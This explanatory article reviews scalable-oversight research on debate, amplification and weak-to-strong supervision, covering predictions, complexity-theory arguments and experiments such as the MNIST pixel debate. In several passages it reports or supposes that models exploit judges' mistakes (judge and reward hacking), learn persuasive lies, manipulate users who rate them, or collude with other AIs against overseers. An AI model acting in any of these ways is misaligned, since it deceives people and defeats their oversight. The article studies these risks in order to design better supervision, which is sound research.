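# Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision: what was predicted and what experiments found

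## How people or weak models are meant to supervise stronger ones

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems accurately when they are more capable than their supervisors. Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision are three proposed methods. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the winner. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, and the model then learns from those answers. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on a weaker model's faulty labels, aiming for the strong model to perform better than the weaker one. OpenAI researchers proposed debate and amplification in 2018 papers and weak-to-strong supervision in a 2023 paper.

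### The trouble with approval

Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Whether an answer is true affects training only through people's opinions of it. This does little harm as long as evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones.

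*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No evaluator can tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Because a sound program and a subtly broken one look the same to the evaluator, training does not favour the sound one, and it favours the broken one if that comes with a more confident explanation. This can happen without any deceit by the model. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

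*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can perform or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying a photograph. They can't control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but they can recognize a good backflip, which is enough for RLHF. Other tasks are too hard for people to perform or judge.

One way to judge a system's decisions is to wait and see how they turn out. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, note that if the system were designing public transit, each piece of feedback would take ten years to arrive. A substitute such as user satisfaction is quicker to measure, but a system that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate the users who report it.

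The supervisor may also be a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it natural for developers to use each generation of models to grade the next. A model judge makes systematic mistakes, and a stronger model in training tends to find them. Judge hacking means exploiting these mistakes to win approval without being right.

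### Debate: let an opponent find the flaw

Irving and colleagues illustrate their debate game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that could change the judge's mind, Bob wins.

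The verdict becomes a zero-sum reward, so Bob's gain is Alice's loss. A learning algorithm then adjusts the debaters' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to make moves like Bob's more likely and moves like Alice's less likely. A single model can play both parts, as Go programs do when they improve by playing themselves. Over many games, an opening answer keeps earning reward only if the judge still accepts it after the strongest objection the model can find.

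Debate was from the start a proposal for training models. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the system can stop after the opening answers, so the user gets a reply without any supporting argument.

Debate depends on the claim, made in "AI safety via debate", that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training pushes both debaters towards honesty, but if a judge finds certain lies more convincing than their refutations, training teaches the model to tell those lies.

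The judge has less to assess because a debate follows a single line of argument. In a debate about where to go on holiday, nobody lists every consideration for and against Bali, and a debater who drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii should lose. The idea is that strong debaters choose the line that gives them the best chance of winning, so if Alice could not defeat the case for Bali on that line, she probably could not have done so on another. Irving and colleagues support this with a complexity-theory proof about idealised judges. They also expect human time to be scarce, so they would train a model to predict the human verdict in most debates.

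Kenton and colleagues run the procedure with current models on competition-style mathematics. The model, prompted as Alice, writes a solution. The same model, prompted as Bob, then writes a critique of it. Unlike in the vacation game, Bob offers no answer of his own. A weaker model, which is kept fixed, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, and both rewards are used to update the weights they share.

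In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only Alice's first response. They would count the game as working even if Bob lies, provided that Alice's solutions are correct. They are more doubtful about debates between models that are already misaligned, because two such models could collude to fool the judge. Training is meant to start before the models reach that point.

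Many experiments on debate involve no training. They stage arguments between existing models, or between people, and count how often the judge picks the right side. This measures how good the reward signal would be at the start of training, but not how good it would be once the debaters have had time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Such experiments also usually assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. The original game in *AI safety via debate* lets both debaters choose their answers, and they may choose the same one.

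### Amplification: give the supervisor assistants

Christiano and colleagues want to help the supervisor without an opponent. In their example, a person, H, must choose between two transit designs for a city but cannot compare them as wholes. H asks copies of the current model, X, smaller questions: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. H then combines the answers into a choice, deciding how much one benefit counts against another. Christiano and colleagues call this team of one person and several copies Amplify^H(X).

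In the next step, distillation, X trains on the original question paired with the team's final answer and learns to give that answer without the steps in between. The improved X replaces the old one as H's assistant, and the process repeats. A copy can now work out the total cost by itself, where before it would have needed help with construction, maintenance and disruption. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the loop as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human answering questions with access to M.

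At first X answers at random, so H works alone and X can learn only what H can already do. In theory, X then improves quickly. Suppose H always asks three subquestions and X copies the team perfectly. After one round X is worth one H. After two rounds it is worth four, because the team it copies is H plus three assistants who are each worth one H. It is worth 13 after three rounds and 121 after five. This is how Christiano and colleagues hope to approximate an "exponentially large team" of copies of H.

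In practice, each round of copying loses some accuracy. If each of three subanswers is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. The gains from teamwork have to exceed such losses for the system to improve.

The method doesn't need to be very efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. But it relies heavily on H, who must be able to split a question usefully even when no one understands the whole of it. No outside score corrects a bad split, because what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H divides the question and reassembles the parts. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues train another model to predict H's choices and use it to produce most of the training data.

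Like amplification, debate breaks questions into subquestions, but in debate, a debater defending one side answers them. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion without having to defend a particular answer to the overall question.

### Weak-to-strong supervision: accept bad labels and hope

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the supervision itself, whereas Burns and colleagues assume the supervision is poor and study what a strong model learns from it.

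Weak-to-strong experiments use a small model in place of the human supervisor. Suppose the task is to tell whether a review is favourable. The researchers train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new reviews, some of which it gets wrong. They train a much larger model only on these labels and test it against the correct ones. If the larger model is more accurate than the small one, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

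Training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so it is not obvious that the student should ever outperform the teacher. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from pretraining, the initial phase of learning from huge amounts of text. It can already recognise a favourable review, for example, so on this view the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities the supervisor wants it to use.

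How well this works should depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Scattered errors follow no simple pattern, so a student that has learned the general idea will tend to override them. But a capable student can learn a consistent error, such as taking every sarcastic review for praise. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would lead the student to imitate the teacher perfectly. The analogous failure in a superhuman model would be to predict what a human evaluator would say when the model has a better answer.

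### Consultancy, and two ways to weaken a judge

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge sees two possible answers and talks to one expert, the consultant, who argues for one of them with no opponent. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the supervisor cannot check the claims of an unreliable expert.

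Consultants are assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who was always convinced would be right exactly half the time. An ordinary assistant trained with RLHF may well be right more often, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Debate could therefore do much better than consultancy without improving on ordinary practice.

Experimenters also need debaters who have some advantage over the judge. In 2018 that was hard to arrange, because people still outperformed machines at most tasks. *AI safety via debate* suggests giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that an information gap stands in for a gap in reasoning ability. Michael and colleagues created such a gap by letting debaters read science fiction stories in full while the judge saw only the short passages the debaters chose to quote.

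In experiments with a capability gap, the debaters are more able than the judge, and the experimenters hide no text from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, with laypeople and weaker models as judges. They used benchmark scores to show that the judge models were weaker, and concede that this is a limited measure.

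An information gap is easier to close than a capability gap. Debaters can keep quoting until the judge has read the entire story, which is partly why Michael and colleagues penalised judges for long debates. With a capability gap, a judge may have every relevant fact and still fail to follow the argument, which is closer to the situation of a person supervising a superhuman system.

The fair baseline also depends on the type of gap. Under an information gap, a judge alone can do little better than guess, so *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares debate with consultancy. Under a capability gap, the paper uses the judge's unaided answers as the baseline, which is often harder to beat because the judge may already know a good deal.

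### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise their results with a ratio called performance gap recovered (PGR), which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

In weak-to-strong experiments, the weak baseline is the teacher's score, the method's score is the student's, and the ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of a test right, the student gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matched the ceiling. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

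The ratio doesn't show how large the gap is. A teacher at 79%, a student at 79.6% and a ceiling at 80% also give 0.6, though few users would notice the improvement. A small gap also makes the PGR unstable. A half-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5 here, but by 0.025 when the gap runs from 60% to 80%. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) notes that noise can make the PGR arbitrarily large when the floor and ceiling are close.

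Kenton and colleagues report that debate training at Google DeepMind raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, against a ceiling of 77.3%. This recovered about 45% of the gap between the starting accuracy and the ceiling, but they call the absolute effect small.

The choice of floor for performance gap recovered (PGR) matters just as much. Kenton and colleagues measure from a model trained on the same judge's verdicts with no opponent, while Burns and colleagues measure from the weak supervisor's own score. The DeepMind judge got 66.7% of the problems right when it solved them itself. With that score as the floor, debate would have a PGR of about 0.76, and training without an opponent would already have reached 0.56.

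## What supporters and critics predicted, 2018 to 2023

Most early statements about these methods are hopes or conditional claims rather than plain forecasts. For example, nobody can test the claim that "debate will find the truth if the judge is good enough" until someone specifies how good the judge has to be, because a defender can blame any failed experiment on the judge.

### What debate's inventors claimed

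The central claim of *AI safety via debate*, published by Irving and colleagues in May 2018, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They write that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting, so it could hold for questions about physics and fail for questions about politics.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (February 2019), proposes testing debate by having one debater argue for the truth and the other for a lie. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. But an experiment can include only the liars that someone has found or trained. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win among debaters picked at random but lose once the debaters had practised. A win for the liar is just as hard to interpret, since a better honest debater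 might have refuted the lie.

If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own). They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

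Debate training might not keep both debaters honest. Once both became honest, they would have no lies to practise on and could forget how to refute them. One of them would then go back to lying and win for a while, so experiments would show honesty rising and falling during training. The hope that debate training doesn't make a model less capable fails if the model answers fewer questions correctly than the same model trained directly.

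Irving and colleagues argue that the judge should have settled on a view by the end of a debate. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, they write, "the model is not working". Experimenters can check this by asking for the judge's opinion after every turn.

Irving and colleagues' broadest hypothesis is that optimal play in debate produces "honest, aligned information far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single logical step. The judge can check that step without knowing what most of the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

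One paper treats a proof about idealised judges as encouraging, but says that debate with real people and models "requires extensive testing and analysis before the model can be trusted". This is a condition for using debate, so it can't turn out false as a forecast can.

### Whether people are good enough judges

Irving and Askell expect debate to magnify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge can follow reasoning they could not have produced, and will give up a bias once a debater exposes it. A weak judge rewards debaters who appeal to their biases, and training makes debaters better at this. Debate would therefore "work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below the threshold".

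Experimenters could test the threshold idea by showing the same debates to judges of varying ability. If the idea is right, debate should make the best judges more accurate and the worst less accurate. If debate helped every judge, even a little, the idea would look wrong, at least for that range of judges. Irving and Askell call the idea "only intuition" and allow that the threshold may differ from question to question. They don't predict whether people are above or below it.

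"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) suggests a test based on an earlier study of hiring. Researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to employers, and otherwise identical résumés got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. In the proposed test, two debaters would argue over whether to call an applicant back. If an argument based on the name strikes the judge as racist and loses, debate should reduce discrimination. If the judge shares the prejudice, debate could increase it. The experimenters don't need to know which applicant is best, because the name should make no difference.

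Irving and Askell are more hopeful about finding or training better judges. Forecasting research found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, stayed accurate for years and improved with practice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes a similar search for "superjudges". The search succeeds only if good judges remain good on unfamiliar subjects, because debate is most needed for questions where nobody has the correct answers.

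### The worry that persuasion beats truth

*AI safety via debate* itself discussed this worry, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" The paper considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but without a definition of honesty, they could collect that reward by telling the same lie. It therefore kept the game zero-sum, so that each debater gains by exposing the other's lies.

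In 2018, critics discussing *AI safety via debate* on the forum LessWrong asked what happens when a debater can't defeat a manipulative argument by exposing it. If one debater, Alice, uses a conspiracy theory in a debate about history, and the judge is prone to believe such theories, her opponent Bob has to notice the trick and counter it before the judge is convinced. One commenter asked how anyone could know that people have only the weaknesses Bob can protect them from. One of Irving's co-authors replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". He thought that limiting debaters to short statements would help but not solve the problem.

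The critics also expected debate to be unfair to some true answers. Suppose Alice supports her answer with ten weak pieces of evidence and says how confident she is in each. Her estimates are honest but imperfect, and each is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and her opponent, Bob, can attack that one and ignore the rest. An answer that rests on one decisive fact gives him fewer targets. Experimenters could test for this bias by comparing how often honest debaters win on each type of question. The co-author was fairly optimistic that some change to the rules could fix it.

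Short debates may also favour answers that are easy to defend. If two models each write a program, the better-designed program may lose to the faster one, because speed takes less explaining. Irving answered that one could also call this a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of".

In *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Richard Ngo was persuaded by the theory that human reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments and only secondarily to learn about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that this "seems obviously false". Even if the theory is right, it doesn't settle whether debate works, because people who reason to win have discovered a great deal but are also good at defending what they already believe.

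Supporters and critics disagree most about what happens as debaters get better at winning. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, extra skill should help the honest side more, and judges should become more accurate. If persuasion matters more than truth, judges' accuracy should level off or fall. Testing this would require keeping the judge fixed while the debaters improve.

### Whether people can coordinate copies of a model

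In their October 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues said they thought it "likely" that the method would apply to real tasks too large for a person to judge, but they left a convincing demonstration to future work.

The key assumption in "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. The paper points out that organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests. It argues that copies of a model should be easier to manage, because their training gives them no aim except to answer the question in front of them. The copies can also work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel.

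Experimenters could test the assumption by giving the same hard questions to a single copy of the model and to a person assisted by several copies. If the assisted person does no better, the assumption is false for those questions. If the assisted person does better, they still have to repeat the comparison after each round of distillation.

Christiano and colleagues could not test the assumption, because a hand-written program split up the questions in their experiments. They say the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

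They also expected a model to need far fewer examples to learn how people split questions than to learn how to answer them directly. On their toy tasks, it needed tens of thousands of examples to learn splitting and tens of millions to learn answering. They thought real tasks would require more examples for both, but that splitting would probably still need far fewer.

Yudkowsky had already objected to earlier, informal versions of amplification in a summary dated 16 March 2018, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. He could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". He thought Christiano's answers dealt with one difficulty at a time and made others worse.

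Imitation is an example of the sort of conflict Yudkowsky had in mind. He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he did not accept this for a model trained to maximise the person's approval. However, in the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety via debate*, a defender of amplification wrote that no model would have the capacity to imitate an expert exactly, and concluded that amplification needed either a better method of imitation or some reinforcement learning. Using reinforcement learning would again mean training a model to seek approval.

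Christiano argued in defence that, at each step, a system people already trust would train one only slightly more capable, and the new model would stay trustworthy. One reply was that even the first step needs a powerful learner, which might develop aims of its own.

Yudkowsky's objection is a challenge to produce a working design. One complete working system would answer it, but a failed attempt would not prove him right, since a different design might succeed.

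### What sandwiching was meant to deliver

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on models that outperform some people but not others. For example, bilingual people could first train a model to translate between English and French, using demonstrations and feedback. People who speak only one of the languages would then try to train it equally well, using any help that would also work on other tasks. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

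She guessed that a combination of methods would work. Models could explain technical terms or give simpler reasons for their answers, people could divide a problem among themselves, and researchers could train the human workers better. If the less able group still fell well short of the experts with all this help, her guess would be wrong for that task.

She also asked whether a method would scale, meaning that the human work should not have to increase much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer. A method that matches the experts today could still fail this test.

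Cotra was "a lot less confident" about particular projects than about the general idea. She warned that the models of 2021 might be too weak to help their overseers, though she thought this could change within a couple of years. More broadly, she hoped researchers would encounter serious alignment problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Whether they do depends on how AI develops as a whole, so a sandwiching experiment can't confirm it.

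Cotra was unsure whether any single method could align models at every level of ability. Yudkowsky, commenting on a draft in March 2021, said that no such method was possible, at least for us. Another commenter expected any version of her programme to fail if human feedback was its only measure of success, because a model could learn to produce work that looks good without being good. Sandwiching experiments can partly avoid this problem by having experts check the results, but the objection applies fully once a model surpasses the experts too.

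### Systematic errors and cooperating AIs

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a model that learns their ratings perfectly will learn those errors too. Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote among judges as one remedy for human bias. Voting can cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the judges share. Researchers can test this claim on current models by looking for errors that raters share and checking whether more capable models exploit them more.

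He also predicted that setting AIs against each other would stop working once they could reason well enough about each other to make reliable bargains. For example, a system that designs a machine and a system that checks the design could agree to share the gains from a harmful design. In a debate, the zero-sum reward gives neither debater a reason to help the other, but an agreement about something outside the debate might.

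Yudkowsky predicted that very capable AIs would cooperate with each other, so a failure to cooperate among current debaters is not evidence against his prediction. If current debaters did cooperate, the problem would have appeared earlier than his argument requires.

### What weak supervision was expected to achieve

In December 2023 Burns and colleagues predicted that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They based this on experiments in which strong models trained on labels from weaker models performed well below the same strong models trained on ground-truth labels. It is one of the clearer forecasts in this literature, though it has no date and no threshold for what counts as scaling poorly.

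"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) expressed the hope that, with much more progress, weak supervisors could reliably draw out what much stronger models know, at least on some important tasks. Developers could then build superhuman reward models, which score another model's outputs, or superhuman safety classifiers, and use them to align other systems.

Burns and colleagues also list reasons why their experiments might give better results than the real case. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which would make human errors easy to copy. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting weak models. The paper calls this difference "imitation saliency".

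They call another difference "pretraining leakage". A strong model's training data probably includes human answers to questions much like those in the tests, for example simple science questions on internet forums. A superhuman model may never have been trained on superhuman answers, so its knowledge could be harder to draw out. Future models might also learn differently from today's, which could make the comparison even less useful.

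Experiments can test some of these doubts. Burns and colleagues suggest having people with a third-grade education, roughly that of an eight-year-old, supervise the strongest current models to see whether the results resemble those with weak model supervisors. They also suggest training a model against a weakly supervised reward model. If the scores rose while the answers got worse, the reward model would have failed, even if it had done well on a fixed test.

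### Statements that experiments can test

1. When both debaters train to win before the same judge, the one defending the truth wins more often than the one defending a lie.
2. As debaters get better at winning, a fixed judge's verdicts become more accurate.
3. Debate makes judges above some level of ability more accurate and judges below it less accurate.
4. A person coordinating several copies of a model answers hard, realistic questions better than one copy does, and the advantage continues through repeated rounds of distillation.
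5. With help from models, non-experts can supervise a model about as well as experts can, and the human work grows little as models get bigger or tasks get longer.
6. Plain training on a weaker supervisor's judgements leaves a strong model well short of what it could do with correct labels.
7. Human raters share systematic errors, and more capable models trained on their ratings exploit those errors more.
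8. AIs that developers set to argue against or check each other start to cooperate against the overseer once they are capable enough.

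## The complexity proof behind debate and the first pixel experiment

*AI safety via debate* presents a theorem and an experiment to support the idea that a weak judge can get correct answers from much stronger debaters. The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm, and the experiment uses pictures of handwritten digits.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, n. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Methods that need 2^n steps quickly become impractical as n grows. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to complete that many.

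The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime. NP contains the yes-or-no questions where every "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, finding out whether a giant sudoku has a solution may take an enormous search, but a completed grid is easy to check.

PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can erase and reuse memory, so it can check 2^100 possibilities one after another in a small space. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. Winning one game doesn't prove that she can force a win, because her opponent may have made a mistake.

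P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. So nobody has proved that debate can do more in this theory than a single adviser can.

### Why an opponent helps the judge

In the theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. On its own, H can answer only questions in P. If one adviser gives H evidence to check, H can also settle questions in NP. An opponent takes the judge further, as this statement about three true-or-false variables shows:

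There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes "(x or y) and (y differs from z)" true.

Alice claims the statement is true, and Bob claims it is false. Alice chooses x and z, the "there is" variables, and Bob chooses y. They choose in the order the variables appear. Alice sets x to true, Bob sets y to false, and Alice sets z to true. The judge puts these values into the expression, which comes out true, so Alice wins. If Bob had set y to true, Alice would have set z to false and still won. If Alice had set x to false, Bob could have won by setting y to false. Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, which is what it means for the statement to be true.

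If Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y, Bob can give y the same value as z and win every time, so the reordered statement is false. But a single adviser could still show the judge x true, y false and z true, which makes the expression true. The judge can't tell from those values that an opponent would have made y true.

To prove the original statement without an opponent, an adviser would have to list a reply to every move Bob might make. With 100 variables, half of them Bob's, the list would have to cover the 2^50 ways Bob could play, and nobody knows how to shorten it in general. A judge trying every combination of values would need 2^100 checks. In a debate, the players make 100 moves and the judge checks only the final line.

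Irving and colleagues match each step up in the judge's reach to a way of training models:

| Help for the judge | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question | P | Supervised learning |
| One adviser | There is an x that H accepts | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two debaters, one move each | There is an x that H accepts for every y | Σ₂P, between NP and PSPACE | Two-round games |
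| Two debaters, polynomially many moves | "There is" and "for every" alternate to the end | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to translate any PSPACE question into a formula with alternating choices. It doesn't show that debate gives the right answer with a particular judge, such as a person.

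Counting primes is one of the paper's examples. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says four for the numbers below 8 and three for 8 to 15. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges 12 to 15, then 14 to 15, and finally 15 alone. The judge finds that 15 is not prime, and Alice loses. If she had said six and divided it honestly, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

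That debate took four rounds of halving. For numbers up to 2^100, the debate would take 100 rounds, while the best known algorithm for an exact count needs roughly 2^50 steps. The judge only has to check some sums and test one number.

### What the proof assumes

The debaters still have to do the search, because Bob can challenge the false half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play almost perfectly would sometimes miss arguments but would not deliberately mislead the judge, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". Later debates between people revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater can't find the flaw in a long false argument.

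The judge must also make no mistakes on the small steps. Suppose a judge can test every number below 128 correctly except 91, which is 7 × 13 but which the judge thinks is prime. There are 31 primes below 128, but Alice says 32 and counts 91 among them. At each stage only the half containing 91 has a false count, so Bob has to challenge that half. The debate ends at 91, which the judge calls prime, and Alice wins. If she had said 31, Bob could have steered the debate to 91 and won. The judge is wrong about fewer than 1% of the numbers but gives the wrong verdict on the total every time, because the debaters choose which number it will test.

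A third assumption is that the question has a definite answer. Debate can check a long simulation by the same halving method, but only if each step determines the next. If the steps involve chance, Alice could claim that 100 tosses of a fair coin will all come up heads. Bob can't point to a false step, because each toss could easily come up heads. Fixing the random numbers in advance would restore the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

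Some questions also need longer debates than people have time to judge. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and defends the admission. If the debate is about who would win a long game, Alice can say that 100 moves are too few to settle it. Alice and Bob then play 100 moves, in which Bob tries to win and Alice tries to hold out. If she survives, she has shown that the debate is too short to answer the question.

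*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, lists some of these gaps in the 2018 theory: human judgement is noisy and expensive, and real debaters have limited computing power. Its theorems also address the goal of having an honest debater with limited computing power beat a liar with no such limit.

The 2018 paper calls its complexity arguments "analogies only" and says practical models are not expected to solve every problem in PSPACE. Still, the theorem shows that a supervisor with good enough debaters can reward correct answers they can't check directly, contrary to one pessimistic argument.

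Go is probably the closest thing to a working example of debate. The program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself and became superhuman, even though the rules determine only who won and don't assess individual moves. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats such games as some evidence that debate could compete with other ways of solving problems. But Go is always scored correctly, so it provides no evidence about judges who make mistakes.

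### The 2018 pixel game

Apart from some informal games between people, *AI safety via debate* reports one experiment. It uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with white strokes on a black background. Two debaters see the whole image, and each names a digit. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel to the judge until the judge has seen four or six. They can't lie about the pixels, but they can choose misleading ones.

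Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when given six pixels and 48.2% when given four, compared with about 10% for guessing. They then kept the judge fixed.

The debaters were not trained. A search program chose each move by running 10,000 trial continuations and using the judge to score them, which was meant to approximate perfect play. The experimenters had one debater argue for the true digit and the other for a false one.

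In the main version, the liar has to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. The judge compares only its scores for the two named digits. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as a win for the honest debater only if it won all nine games. In a version that is harder for the honest debater, the liar names nothing in advance and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit.

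| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar names nothing | Debate, liar names a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The best-known figures from the experiment, 88.9% and 85.2%, are for the version in which the liar names a digit. The harder version, in which the liar doesn't, is closer to the random-pixel test because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. With six pixels, debate improves accuracy over random pixels by 15 points in the harder version, compared with 29.5 in the easier one. Much of debate's advantage in this game therefore comes from making the liar commit to one digit.

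The order of play mattered a little. With six pixels and a named lie, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time when moving first and 90.4% when moving second.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, for example, because most of its strokes also fit an 8. An honest debater could have refuted this by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only non-black pixels. So at least some of the errors probably came from the rules and not from the judge's limited ability.

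OpenAI presented the experiment as a preliminary proof of concept. It supports the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but only for one kind of image and one judge. The liar still won on about one image in nine, even though both sides searched hard for the best moves.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* reports that Kovařík (2019) extended the game by using debate to train an image classifier. The classifier guessed a label for each image, a debater defended the guess, and the classifier learned from it only if the defender won. The classifier never saw the correct labels, yet its accuracy was higher than the honest debater's win rate, probably because some errors in the verdicts cancelled out. The debaters searched only 100 continuations per move, so this was a modest test of learning from strong opponents.

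### Why the game does not test the theorem

The judge in the theorem has all the information it needs but can't search through every possibility, while the judge in the pixel game lacks information. A network of about the same size can recognise over 99% of MNIST digits when it sees the whole image, so a judge shown the whole image would hardly need the debaters.

The pixel judge also makes many mistakes, while the theorem assumes a judge that makes none. It learned from randomly chosen pixels, so it can't account for a liar having chosen half of the pixels it sees. The dispute about primes narrowed to the number 15, but the dispute about pixels never narrows to a step the judge can check, because each new pixel only adds to the evidence.

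The comparison with random pixels also doesn't show whether having an opponent made a difference. The 2018 experiment didn't test a consultant, a single debater choosing pixels alone, which might have done as well as two debaters.

### The 2026 re-run

In August 2026, researchers published a new version of the experiment that added consultancy. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also made a "whitened" version of each, removing simple statistical differences between the classes so that a classifier relying on them could only guess. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them.

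The consultant in this experiment chose its own answer instead of being assigned one. It searched for the answer and four cells that would make the judge most confident, whether or not the answer was true. In debate, Alice committed to an answer, and she and Bob each revealed two cells. When the judge was fixed, Bob offered no answer of his own and only tried to lower the judge's confidence in Alice's.

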